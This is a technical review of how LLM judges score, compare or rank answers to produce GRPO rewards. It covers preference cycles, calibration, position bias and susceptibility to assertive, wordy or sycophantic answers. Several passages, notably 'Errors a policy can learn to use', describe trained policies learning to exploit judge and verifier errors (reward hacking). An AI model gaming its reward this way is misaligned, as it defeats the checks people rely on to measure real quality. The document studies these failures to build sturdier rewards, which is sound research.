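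In training, removing cycles raised the larger policy's Arena-Hard score from 51.6 with plain win rates to 52.9, and the smaller policy's from 51.9 to 52.5. The first gain is about twice its standard error and the second about equal to it. HodgeRank, a least-squares method, scored 52.5 with the larger policy, 0.9 points above win rates, although the two rewards are nearly identical. When the judge compares every pair, HodgeRank's scores are just wins minus losses, so apart from the handling of ties it gives GRPO the same advantages as win rates. This suggests that much of the gain from removing cycles could be chance. Still, removing cycles scored higher than win rates with all four judge prompts that Liu and colleagues tried.

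There is also reason to expect only small gains from removing cycles. With the main prompt, the judge picked the better answer 85.7% of the time on a standard test and produced cycles in 6.7% of groups of four. If its errors were independent and equally likely for every pair, about 34% of the groups would contain a cycle. Most of its errors must therefore be of a kind that rarely causes cycles. Some may be consistent, such as always preferring the longer answer. Others may swap two answers that are next to each other in quality, which changes the order without creating a cycle. Removing cycles doesn't correct either kind of error. In the researchers' simulations, 85% of the deleted verdicts were wrong, but those simulations assume independent errors.

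Gupta and Kumar tested the idea against human rankings and found no benefit. Ranking systems in the order with the fewest contradictions, instead of by win rate, improved agreement with the human rankings for one judge, reduced it for another and made no difference for the other two. In both cases where agreement changed, only one pair of summarisation systems had swapped places.

A low cycle rate isn't a sign of accuracy. The prompt with the fewest cycles, 2.3%, was the least accurate of the four, at 76.8%. It made the judge declare more ties, and ties can't form cycles.

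### When the cycle is real

Some preferences may be cyclic without any error. Take three answers that a judge compares on accuracy, clarity and tone:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

A judge that picks whichever answer is better on more criteria can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A while applying its rule correctly every time. Deleting one of these verdicts to break the cycle would discard correct information, a risk Liu and colleagues acknowledge. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* argues that a fully general model of preferences has to allow cycles, but it also treats fewer cycles as generally a sign of a better judge.

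Some training methods avoid the problem by maximising the chance of winning directly, without assuming that a score lies behind it. Zhao and colleagues write the goal as finding the policy π that maximises

average over opponents M of P(π's answer beats M's answer)

This is well defined even if the preferences are cyclic, but the best policy depends on the opponents. C is the best reply to a model that always gives answer A, and B is the best reply to one that always gives C.

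Another approach is to look for a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time, called a Nash equilibrium. In the example, such a policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time. Direct Nash Optimization, as summarised by Zhao and colleagues, searches for one by having the policy compete against itself. When they tried their own version, the AlpacaEval win rate was 33.4% before training and 32.5% after 500 steps. This is weak evidence against the original method, because their policy competed against a fixed opponent rather than itself.

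Win rates within a group come close to this kind of self-play, because an answer's win rate against random answers from its group estimates its chance of beating the current policy. The estimate is unbiased even if preferences are cyclic and each answer faces only two opponents. But this doesn't guarantee that training converges. If C beats A, B beats C and A beats B, a policy that mostly gives A will learn to give C, then B, then A again, unless something slows it down, such as a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version.

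## Does scoring answers one at a time lose accuracy or calibration?

Only comparisons can produce cycles, but a judge that produces few cycles can still put answers in the wrong order. To find out which format orders answers better, researchers have to give the same judge the same answers in both formats, as several did in 2025 and 2026. Comparing usually did better, by a few to twenty percentage points, though scoring did better in a few tests.

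### A stronger judge that scored worse

In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Hao Yu tested two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, as judges of attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. The test used 279 moments from five stages of a policy's training. At each moment, several attempts were under way, and a short text described what each lander did from then on. This produced 2,046 descriptions and 6,792 pairs.

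The judges scored every description from 0 to 10, ranked all the descriptions from the same moment (ties allowed), and compared 823 of the pairs. They did the rankings and comparisons in two orders. The simulator's reward determined which description was better, and a tie counted as half right.

| Judge | Scoring each | Ranking the group | Comparing two | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
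| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Flash was 1.4 points better than Flash-Lite at ranking but 1.8 points worse at scoring. Its scores clustered at 0 (274 descriptions) and 9 (731 descriptions), so half of its pairs tied, compared with only 2.7% when it ranked them. Upgrading from Flash-Lite to Flash while still scoring answers one at a time would therefore have cost more and made the rewards slightly worse.

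Ties don't explain the whole gap. The figures imply that when Flash gave two descriptions different scores, the higher score was right about 61% of the time. Its rankings were right 66% of the time across all pairs, including the closest ones.

The low accuracy in every format is partly due to how the simulator awards its landing bonus. Both judges ranked almost perfectly when one of the two landers had crashed, but were only 62% to 66% accurate when one had come to rest and the other had run out of time. In 76% of those timeouts, the lander was already standing still on both legs, and the simulator withheld the bonus only because the engines were still firing slightly. The judges' instructions didn't mention that rule, so some of Flash's ties at 9 may have been reasonable. The judges also did very little reasoning, and descriptions of landings are much simpler than essays.

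### Chat and reasoning

Landesberg ran a similar test on chat answers. GPT-5 scored both answers in 7,000 pairs from 0 to 100 and also compared them directly. The scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs and the comparisons on 3.9%. With ties counted as half right, scoring was 60.5% accurate and comparing 80.6%. Most of this gap comes from ties, because scores that differed agreed with the reference labels 75.2% of the time, not far below the 81.1% for comparisons. The reference labels favoured one answer in about 87% of the pairs with tied scores, and the comparisons were 78.5% accurate on those pairs, so GPT-5 could often tell apart answers it had scored equally.

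In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models judge their own solutions to math and programming problems, either one at a time or in pairs, rating each solution from 1 to 10 in both formats. Choosing among 16 solutions by pairwise judging raised the success rate by up to 10% over scoring each solution alone. Pairwise judging also did better when both methods used the same number of calls, though the model has twice as much to read in each comparison. Part of the gain may come from other features of the pairwise method, which focuses on comparing closely matched solutions and gives decisive wins more weight.

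Judges can benefit from seeing a second answer even when they still have to grade each one. *MENLO* (2025) tested how well models judge whether text in 47 languages sounds native. Grading two answers together instead of separately improved accuracy at picking the better one by up to 18%. Adding graded examples to the prompt when the judge saw one answer at a time helped much less, which suggests that the judge needs another answer to the same prompt for comparison.

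### Tests that scoring won

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested four judges on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs with known preferences. The table gives each format's best accuracy, with or without written reasoning. "Top" columns use the judge's single most likely output, and "average" columns use the probability-weighted average of all the outputs it considered.

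| Judge | Scoring, top | Comparing, top | Scoring, average | Comparing, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 89.7% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 75.2% | 79.3% | 76.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 68.9% | 72.1% | 71.0% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 71.0% | 75.2% | 70.8% |

Comparing was better than scoring for all four judges when they gave a single output. With averaging, scoring was better for the three small judges, because averaging removes most of the ties. The researchers suggest that only a strong judge can make good use of a second answer. On MT-Bench, however, comparing was better for Mistral even with averaging (80.4% against 74.0%), so scoring isn't always better for small judges.

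In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained pointwise and pairwise judges on the same 22,000 pairs. The pointwise judge was more accurate when a pairwise verdict counted as correct only if it was right in both answer orders. The pointwise judge gave tied scores on as few as 9% of pairs, while up to 20% of the pairwise verdicts changed with the order. This measure is stricter for the pairwise judge, which has to be right twice. In training, a developer can average the results from the two orders, which turns contradictory verdicts into ties.

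Landesberg also had judges pick the best of four answers, either by scoring each answer or by comparing all six pairs. Surprisingly, scoring did better in two small tests, which covered only 40 and 100 prompts. GPT-5's scores achieved 79.8% of the possible improvement over a random pick, and its comparisons 68.6%. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 26.2% and 12.3%. Comparing also used more than twice as many tokens. On 3,741 prompts, comparisons achieved 51.3% and scores 20.7%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. It isn't clear why the results conflict. A large gain from comparing separate pairs evidently doesn't guarantee a gain on groups of answers, which are what training uses.

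### Why scores lose information

Coarse scales are one cause. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that four judges' scores on a 5-point scale conflicted with their own comparisons in 23% to 37% of pairs, including pairs where the scores tied but the comparison didn't. Scales of 10 and 100 points reduced the conflicts.

A finer scale helps only if the judge uses it. Moving from a 9-point to a 99-point scale cut ties between Llama-3.1-8B's most likely scores on RewardBench pairs from 35% to 24%, but GPT-4o's ties rose from 17% to 20%. In a simulation by Landesberg, scores rounded to 5 levels achieved 40.8% of the possible improvement, compared with 54.9% for 20 levels and 57.6% for unrounded scores. Twenty levels would therefore be nearly enough if the scores were spread across them, but GPT-5 put most of its scores on a few of the roughly 20 levels it used.

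Bunching gets worse as the policy improves, because more answers score near the top of the scale. In one example from Singh and colleagues, 12 of 16 solutions scored 10 out of 10, and 9 of those 12 were wrong. If the other four had scored 5, GRPO would have given all 12 an advantage of +0.58, encouraging three wrong solutions for every right one. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fiction, using scores from a fixed list of criteria as the reward. The reward rose nearly to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its starting version didn't consistently improve. They argue that a reward based on win rates doesn't saturate this way, because an answer's opponents improve along with it. That keeps the rewards spread out as long as the judge can still tell the answers apart.

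The judge's standard can also shift. *UniCreative* (2026) argues that an "8/10" for creative writing is ambiguous without a fixed reference, and that comparing answers removes the effect of a prompt's difficulty. However, GRPO already removes that effect from scores by subtracting the group's mean score.

Shifts between calls are more harmful. If the judge happens to be strict when it reads answer A and lenient when it reads B, subtracting the mean doesn't help. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) measured this by judging the same answers repeatedly. The rewards had a variance of 0.026 when the judge scored each answer alone and 0.016 when it ranked the group in one call. This is evidence that ranking answers together holds them to a shared standard. The comparison would be more convincing if it also accounted for how far apart each method places the answers, because a reward that barely distinguishes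 them would also have a low variance.

### What comparisons leave out

A group of uniformly bad answers still has a winner. *RankBuffer* (2026) describes a common way to turn a ranking into rewards:

reward = 2(*n* − *s*)/(*n* − 1) − 1

where *n* is the number of answers and *s* is an answer's rank. The best gets +1 and the worst −1, whether they are all excellent or all useless. The scheme has one absolute rule, which is that an empty answer always gets −1.

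GRPO discards most of this information. Scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6 give the same advantages as scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 or a plain ranking, so the ranking loses nothing that the update would have used. Scoring and ranking differ when all four answers are equally bad. If each scores 1, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, whereas a strict ranking still trains it to write more answers like the "best" one.

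Comparisons also don't record how badly an answer lost. Yu considers a choice between an option that always earns 0 and one that earns 1 with 90% probability and −20 otherwise. The risky option wins 90% of comparisons but earns −1.1 on average. In simulations of this kind, training on comparisons led to the risky option in all 20 runs. GRPO with exact scores did the same, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which a single −20 makes very large. Only training on scores without that division led to the safer option, which it did in all 20 runs. A developer who wants rare disasters to count fully, for example in a model that gives medical advice, needs to use scores and drop the division.

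### Noise when the answers are alike

Wang and colleagues' complaint about an "illusory advantage" in image generators was that GRPO magnifies tiny differences between scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) writes each reward as

*r* = *f* + *ε*

where *f* is the answer's true quality and *ε* is noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 within the group, the scores correlate with quality at 0.89 and put about 85% of pairs in the right order. If the answers are much more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation falls to 0.37 and only 62% of pairs are in the right order.

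The update should be smaller for the second group, but dividing by the standard deviation makes it just as large. According to *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026), the squared advantages in a group of *n* can sum to at most *n*. With plain division, they reach that total whenever the rewards differ at all. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards, so a tenth of the variance means ten times the minimum noise.

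Switching to comparisons doesn't solve this by itself. A pairwise judge that assesses each answer independently, with the same noise, would also get 85% of pairs right in the first group and 62% in the second. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* points out that with groups of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference. Scores and comparisons that agree on the order then produce the same update.

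The formats do differ if the developer leaves out the division, as in Dr. GRPO, which *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes as only subtracting the mean. The table shows how large the advantages are in a group of eight equally good answers, as a percentage of their size in a group with clear differences. The group with clear differences has a quality spread of 1 and noise of 0.5 for scores, and a fully correct order for comparisons.

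| Reward for equally good answers | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that all tie | 0% | 0% |
| Scores with noise of 0.5 | 45% | 100% |
| Win rates from 28 separate coin flips | 58% | 100% |
| One strict ranking of all eight | 100% | 100% |

The spread of win rates shrinks when answers are equally good, because separate coin-flip comparisons rarely give one answer seven wins and another none. A strict ranking always has the same spread, so leaving out the division can't protect against a judge that ranks equal answers arbitrarily. The judge has to be able to declare a tie, and a coarse scale helps in this one respect because it often gives equally good answers the same score.

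Judges can do better than chance on close pairs. GPT-5's comparisons were 66.3% accurate on the chat answers with the smallest gaps in quality and 94.1% on those with the largest. Yu's judges, by contrast, were near chance on close pairs in every format. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested six judges on pairs of student essays, and all six were least consistent when human graders had given both essays the same mark. Gemma-3-12B's consistency was 0.78 on those pairs and 0.95 when the marks differed by two or more. For the smaller Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 0.19 and 0.53. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls decisive verdicts on answers with almost equal average scores the "pairwise–pointwise gap". Comparing the answers may reveal a difference the scores missed, or the judge may be guessing, and only a reference label can show which.

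Random verdicts on close pairs may do little harm, because they push the policy in random directions that cancel out over many groups. Yu proves that the average update still points in a useful direction when errors are concentrated on close pairs, and tests this by flipping about 25% of the verdicts in the landing task. The final score was 262 with no flips, 258 when the flips fell mostly on close pairs, and 70 when they fell equally on all pairs.

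*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) found a small benefit from random order on math problems. Ordinary GRPO averaged 36.3% on four tests. Ranking all correct solutions above wrong ones, but ordering each of those two sets at random, gave 37.5%. Using a trained ranking model to order each set gave 38.0%. Most of the gain over GRPO therefore didn't depend on judging quality. However, the differences are small, and the correctness labels kept the random ordering from placing wrong solutions above correct ones.

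Near-ties are a bigger problem when the policy produces little else. Yu used Flash-Lite's rankings to train a lander that also had to finish on the left half of the pad. Before training, the judge had picked the left landing in 98% of left-right pairs. But early in training almost every comparison was between two crashes, and in the first version every run was still crashing at the end. Adding speed and leg contact to the descriptions helped the judge compare clearly different crashes, but its accuracy on similar ones stayed near chance. The policies then learned to finish on the left, but only 27% of attempts landed, compared with 92% when the verdicts were always correct.

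### Three kinds of calibration

"Calibration" can mean three things here, and arguments about formats often mix them up.

| Kind | What it requires | Format that serves it | Does GRPO use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a group | Gaps between rewards match gaps in quality | Fine-grained scores; comparisons mainly give the order | Yes, but division removes the overall size of the gaps |
| Across prompts and over time | A 7 always means the same quality | Scores only | No, it subtracts the group's mean |
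| Stated confidence | Answers given a 70% chance of winning win 70% of the time | Comparisons that report a probability | No, unless the probability is the reward |

Singh and colleagues say that scoring suffers from "calibration collapse" because the judge has nothing to compare an answer with. As evidence, they cite wrong solutions that score as high as right ones. This evidence concerns the first kind, which matters most for training.

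*RealMath-Eval* (2026) emphasises whether a score has a fixed meaning, which a teacher needs when grading one student's proof. Only scores can provide this, although they may do it badly, so a run that uses only comparisons needs a separate measure to track progress or discard prompts on which every answer is bad. Better calibration doesn't improve the order within a group, however. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges' scores with a curve that preserved their order, their overall correlation with the reference labels rose by about 23% on average, but the quality of the answers they picked hardly changed.

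A judge's confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right. Landesberg asked a judge for the probability that answer A was better than answer B on 490 pairs. The stated probabilities were off by 12 percentage points on average, and those taken from the judge's output tokens were off by 27. In the group where the token probabilities averaged 98% for A, A was better only 61% of the time. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), which tested judges on the relevance of search results, found that they were almost equally confident in a comparison whether they were right or wrong. A developer who uses such probabilities as rewards, so that an uncertain verdict counts for less, should first check them against pairs where the better answer is known.

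## Which formats are easier to mislead?

A judge that orders ordinary answers well can still be misled by features unrelated to quality, such as a confident tone. Comparing takes more resources than scoring and usually orders answers better, but in the most direct test so far, it was much more vulnerable to these features.

### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had a language model rewrite existing answers in one of three styles while keeping the content. The assertive version sounded confident and authoritative, the prolix version used long sentences and difficult words, and the sycophantic version was exceptionally polite. The researchers call these features distractors. Four open models served as judges, two with 3 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion. They compared answers in pairs, seeing each pair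 in both orders and with ties allowed, and also scored each answer from 1 to 7.

In one experiment with MT-Bench conversations, researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, rewrote the rejected answer, and checked whether the preference flipped.

| Style added to the losing answer | Flipped when scoring | Flipped when comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Prolix | 9.3% | 35.2% |
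| Sycophantic | 9.7% | 34.9% |

These are averages over the four judges, but the gap holds for each of them. The highest flip rate for scoring was 12.0%, and the lowest for comparing was 25.5%. The large judges were no more resistant than the small ones.

Another experiment used 400 requests with three formatting rules each, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs", which a program can check. When two answers followed all the rules and differed only in style, the correct verdict was a tie. Scoring produced a tie in 85% to 93% of these cases, while comparing produced one in only 2% to 7%. The researchers then paired an answer that followed every rule with one that broke some. The better answer could be identified with either format. When the researchers made the worse answer assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two rules, while scores stayed about as accurate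 as before.

The MT-Bench flips aren't necessarily errors, because the judge's original preference may have been wrong. The experiment also included no neutral rewrite to show how many verdicts flip after any change of wording. The judges date from 2024 and, unlike many in current use, wrote no reasoning before their verdicts.

### Does comparing magnify style, or only reveal it?

Tripathi and colleagues argue that viewing answers side by side magnifies superficial differences. If two answers follow the instructions equally well, the judge still has to choose one, and tone may be the most obvious difference left. A judge that reads only one answer has no other answer to contrast it with.

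A simpler explanation is that scores are too coarse to show the bias. Suppose a judge overrates assertive answers by 0.3 points. Rounding to a 7-point scale usually removes that bonus, but when the judge compares an assertive answer with an equally good one, the bonus decides which wins. The judge is then just as biased when it scores, and rounding also hides real differences of 0.3 points.

The rule-breaking experiment helps separate these explanations. If style had the same weight in both formats, a style bonus large enough to reverse a comparison should also produce a tie or a reversal in the scores. The scores mostly stayed correct, so style seems to have more weight in comparisons.

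*The Comparative Trap* (2024) had judges analyse each answer separately before comparing the two, and tested them on adversarial pairs, which are designed to mislead a judge. Separate analysis raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 41% to 61%, while ordinary reasoning before the verdict raised it only to 46%. For Llama-3.1-8B, separate analysis raised accuracy from 61% to 71%, and ordinary reasoning lowered it to 50%. The judges still chose between two answers, so much of the harm from pairwise comparison seems to come from reading the answers together rather than from choosing between them.

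According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, earlier studies found that both people and models are more swayed by wordiness and tone when they compare answers than when they score them, but that scoring is more vulnerable to answers written to deceive the judge.

### Length and style across judges

Judges that score answers one at a time can still be misled. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse one had a misleading feature and the better one didn't. They tested 11 generative judges, which compared the two answers, and 7 scalar reward models, which scored each answer alone. The table shows how many originally correct verdicts became wrong for five of these judges.

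| Judge | Format | Length | Attractive formatting | Assertiveness | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Comparing | 11% | 22% | 6% | 8% |
| o4-mini | Comparing | 31% | 14% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | Comparing | 41% | 22% | 18% | 27% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scoring | 16% | 20% | 6% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scoring | 38% | 35% | 21% | 20% |

The judges differ in size and training, so the table can't isolate the effect of the format. But it shows that the choice of judge can matter as much as the format. A developer could not tell the two scalar models apart by their accuracy on the original pairs, which was 83% for both, but across all the features tested the second lost about twice as many correct verdicts as the first (23% against 11%).

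Preferring longer answers is also not always a bias, since longer answers are often better. On *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark in seven languages, judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people 60.2% (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports only a mild effect in listwise judging. When judges ranked five answers, the longer of any two placed higher 53.7% of the time.

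Newer judges may even be biased against padded answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested seven language models as pairwise judges, along with eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five language models from 2026 penalized padding, often enough to reject better answers because of it. A policy trained with one of them might therefore learn to write answers that are too short. Emotional tone had a larger effect. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made those answers less clear, which would justify some of the changed verdicts.

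### Position bias

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most LLM judges at the time favoured whichever answer came first, a form of position bias.

Recent measurements differ on how much of this bias remains. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs and measured how often the verdict changed, then subtracted how often it changed when they sent the same prompt twice. After this correction, the swap changed 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 for two older judges, but at most 6 for the five from 2026. All eight decision models, which cost far less, still had a clear position bias, of up to 24 verdicts per 100.

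Other studies report much less stable verdicts. On average, the twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* kept only 64.8% of their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers answers that contain advertising, eight judges changed 31% of their verdicts on average, and the most stable judge changed 24%. In *mimeo* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 gave the same verdict in both orders on 54% to 88% of pairs, depending on the question. These figures overstate position bias because they also count random changes and changes between a preference and a tie.

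Long answers may be harder to judge, however. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) counted only the pairs where a judge chose the same position both times. GPT-5.2 did so on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset, and the older GPT-4o-mini did so on 78.7% in another.

The direction of the bias varies too. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders for one. A judge's bias can also reverse between tasks. *Pair Difficulty Matters* found that 97% of GPT-5.4-mini's inconsistent verdicts on school reading texts favoured the first text, while 97% of those on student essays favoured the second. A correction measured on one task could therefore increase the bias on another.

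Judges were least consistent on close pairs of reading texts, as they were with essays. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict whichever text came first for 96% of the pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, but for only 66% of the pairs rated closest. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society* (2025) found the same relationship, though weak, for pairs of research papers.

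*Pair Difficulty Matters* argues that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm to a ranking. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on 22% of the reading texts and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings agreed almost equally well with the teachers' (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). But those rankings covered 200 texts of widely varying difficulty. Eight answers from the same policy are often more alike, so close pairs make up more of the comparisons in training.

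### What an order swap repairs

If a judge always picks the first answer, judging each pair in both orders gives each answer one win. This cancels the bias but provides no information about quality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) estimates that one Gemma judge followed the first position in about 88% of its choices, so those choices gave little evidence of which answers it judged better.

The loss can be calculated. Let *D* be the chance that a judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the chance that it picks the second. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for ranking models, shows that if both orders are equally common and the fitted model ignores position, the judge's estimated sensitivity to quality shrinks by a factor of about

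1 − *D*²

For a judge that picks the first answer 75% of the time, *D* is 0.5 and the factor is 0.75. At 95%, the factor is 0.19. Under Bradley-Terry, the information in each verdict is multiplied by the same factor, so the 95% judge needs about five times as many calls as an unbiased one.

Swapping the order is still useful when the bias is moderate. Averaging the decision models' probabilities over both orders removed the position bias and changed their accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points, but required judging each pair twice. Training the judge helps less reliably. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on both orders of each pair instead of one random order, its flip rate stayed at 37% on one test and fell from 33% to 28% on another. Rewarding it only when it was right in both orders reduced the rates to 29% and 26%.

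Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reduce order bias, as *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) acknowledges about its own tests, which always showed the reference answer first. A fixed order does less harm with a pivot. If the pivot always comes first, every other answer has the same advantage or handicap, so the bias mainly distorts the pivot's own reward.

Scoring also has an order effect, because the parts of the grading rubric appear in an order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) scored answers with the rubric in a fixed order and in balanced orders. Even for the least biased judge, switching between the two changed which answer ranked first in 21% to 38% of cases.

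### Long prompts and long lists

A listwise judge has a longer prompt to read and more positions to confuse. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* describes position bias as stronger in listwise judging than in pairwise judging. In their paper on *ResLPO*, a method for ranking product reviews, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that listwise ranking becomes unstable as the list grows. Very long answers can also exceed the judge's context window, so it returns no valid verdict.

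Position bias isn't always large. In the rankings of five answers in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, an answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on where it was shown, compared with 20% for an unbiased judge.

Correcting position bias in a ranking takes a lot of computation. With eight answers, putting every answer in every position once takes eight calls, with the list shifted by one place each time. Across those calls, the judge reads 64 answers, counting repeats, which is more than the 56 it would read when comparing every pair once. Shuffling the list randomly requires no extra calls, but leaves each ranking with whatever bias its order produced.

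Shuffling also can't remove the influence of the other answers in the list. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama-3 models rank three answers, then replaced one. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 11% of cases when the replaced answer came last, and in 14% to 17% when it came first.

### Errors a policy can learn to use

The policy can learn to exploit a judge's bias towards a particular length, tone or format because it controls these features of its answer. It doesn't control where the answer appears in the judge's prompt, so if the software randomises the order, position bias only adds noise to the reward.

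A misleading feature that is rare in a fixed test causes few errors there, but training makes it more common if it raises the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a policy against an automatic verifier with known errors. At the start, 30.5% of answers were correct and the verifier accepted 69.5%. After only 320 sampled answers, 2.2% were correct and the verifier accepted 99.4%. The starting policy already exploited the errors in over half its answers, which helps explain why the change was so fast.

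More judgments don't solve this, because averaging reduces only errors that vary from call to call. Suppose a judge picks the more assertive of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The majority of 11 independent calls picks it 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 calls picks it 98% of the time, so extra calls make the wrong preference more likely to win. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't help either, since the assertive answer is just as assertive in second place.

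Using several judges helps only if they have different biases. The decision models and the 2026 language models tested by Lukassen and colleagues tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two kinds of judge. In *PRIMEAPE*, majority votes among judges did no better than the best single judge.

Finer rewards can also expose the policy to biases that a plain verdict would hide. Each of four misleading cues shifted the median decision model's probability by more than 10 percentage points, without changing its verdict, on 19% to 24% of prompts. The policy can learn from these shifts if the reward is the probability, but they have no effect if the reward is the verdict. Similarly, an averaged or continuous score can reflect a small preference for style that would disappear if the score were rounded to a whole number.

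Some evidence from training runs favours comparing over scoring. In Wang and colleagues' image experiments, training with a pairwise reward avoided the drift towards dark pictures that occurred with scores. Of their two scoring models, the one whose scores varied less within a group led to reward hacking sooner, which fits their view that GRPO magnifies tiny differences in score. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write. With a scalar reward model, some of its answers became gibberish, while training with a pairwise judge was more stable and gave better final results. But the pairwise judge also wrote out its reasoning, and the two runs used different training algorithms, so something other than the format may have prevented the gibberish.

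## What changes in the trained model when only the format changes?

Most experiments that compare formats also change the judge, the algorithm or the material the judge reads. A few studies from 2026 keep these the same, or nearly so. In those studies, comparing usually produces the better policy, but how much better depends heavily on how the researchers test the policy.

### A small model that judges itself

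Aggarwal and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The same model served as the judge, and it reasoned in writing before giving scores. The versions differed only in whether the judge read one, two or three answers at a time. In the triplet version, it scored every possible set of three answers from the group.

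GPT-4.1 then judged the trained policies on two parts of Arena-Hard, and GPT-4o judged them on AlpacaEval. All results are win rates, with intervals in brackets.

| Format | Calls for eight rollouts | Hard prompts | Creative writing | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 6.4 (5.8–7.1) | 6.9 (5.9–8.0) | 39.2 | 37.5 |
| Pointwise | 8 | 5.3 (4.6–6.1) | 12.4 (10.8–13.8) | 46.2 | 40.1 |
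| Pivot | 14 | 6.3 (5.5–7.1) | 13.9 (12.6–15.1) | 42.8 | 41.0 |
| All pairs | 56 | 8.5 (7.7–9.3) | 14.7 (13.3–16.5) | 49.2 | 43.9 |
| Triplets | 56 | 10.1 (9.2–11.1) | 13.1 (11.7–14.9) | 48.1 | 42.0 |

The call counts for pivot and all pairs assume that the judge sees each pair in both orders, as the paper describes in its method. Its results table instead lists 16 calls for pivot and 28 for all pairs.

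On hard prompts, pointwise training didn't improve the policy and may have made it worse. All-pairs comparison clearly helped, and triplets helped more. On creative writing, all four formats roughly doubled the starting score, and their intervals overlap. The study doesn't report repeated training runs, so the intervals probably don't include variation between runs.

Part of the gain from pointwise scoring came from longer answers. Pointwise scoring raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 7.0 points, but by only 2.6 after correcting for length. All-pairs comparison raised it by 10.0 points, or 6.4 after the same correction.

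Changing the format also changes how many scores are averaged into each reward. A pointwise reward is a single score, while an all-pairs reward averages 14 scores and a triplet reward averages 21. A judge this small is probably noisy, so averaging alone could explain some of the improvement. The pivot results on hard prompts fit this explanation, because most answers get only two scores and the win rate is closer to pointwise than to all pairs. Scoring each answer alone 14 times would separate the effect of averaging from that of the format, but Aggarwal and colleagues didn't try it. The gap might be smaller with a large judge whose single scores are already reliable.

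### Tournaments for research reports

*Tournament-GRPO* covers a harder task, in which the policy searches the web, reads pages and writes a long report. Its reward works as follows:

1. The software shuffles the eight reports for a question and pairs them up.
2. The judge reads each pair, along with a list of criteria for that question, and picks a winner.
3. Each winner gets a point and advances to the next round, until one report remains.
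4. The software repeats the knockout several times with new random pairs and adds up the points.
5. It rescales the totals so that the best report gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then adds 1 to any report in the required format.

A single knockout gives the eight reports 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points, so half of them tie for last. Repeating the tournament breaks most of these ties. A second version has the judge read four reports at a time and pick two, which takes three calls per tournament instead of seven.

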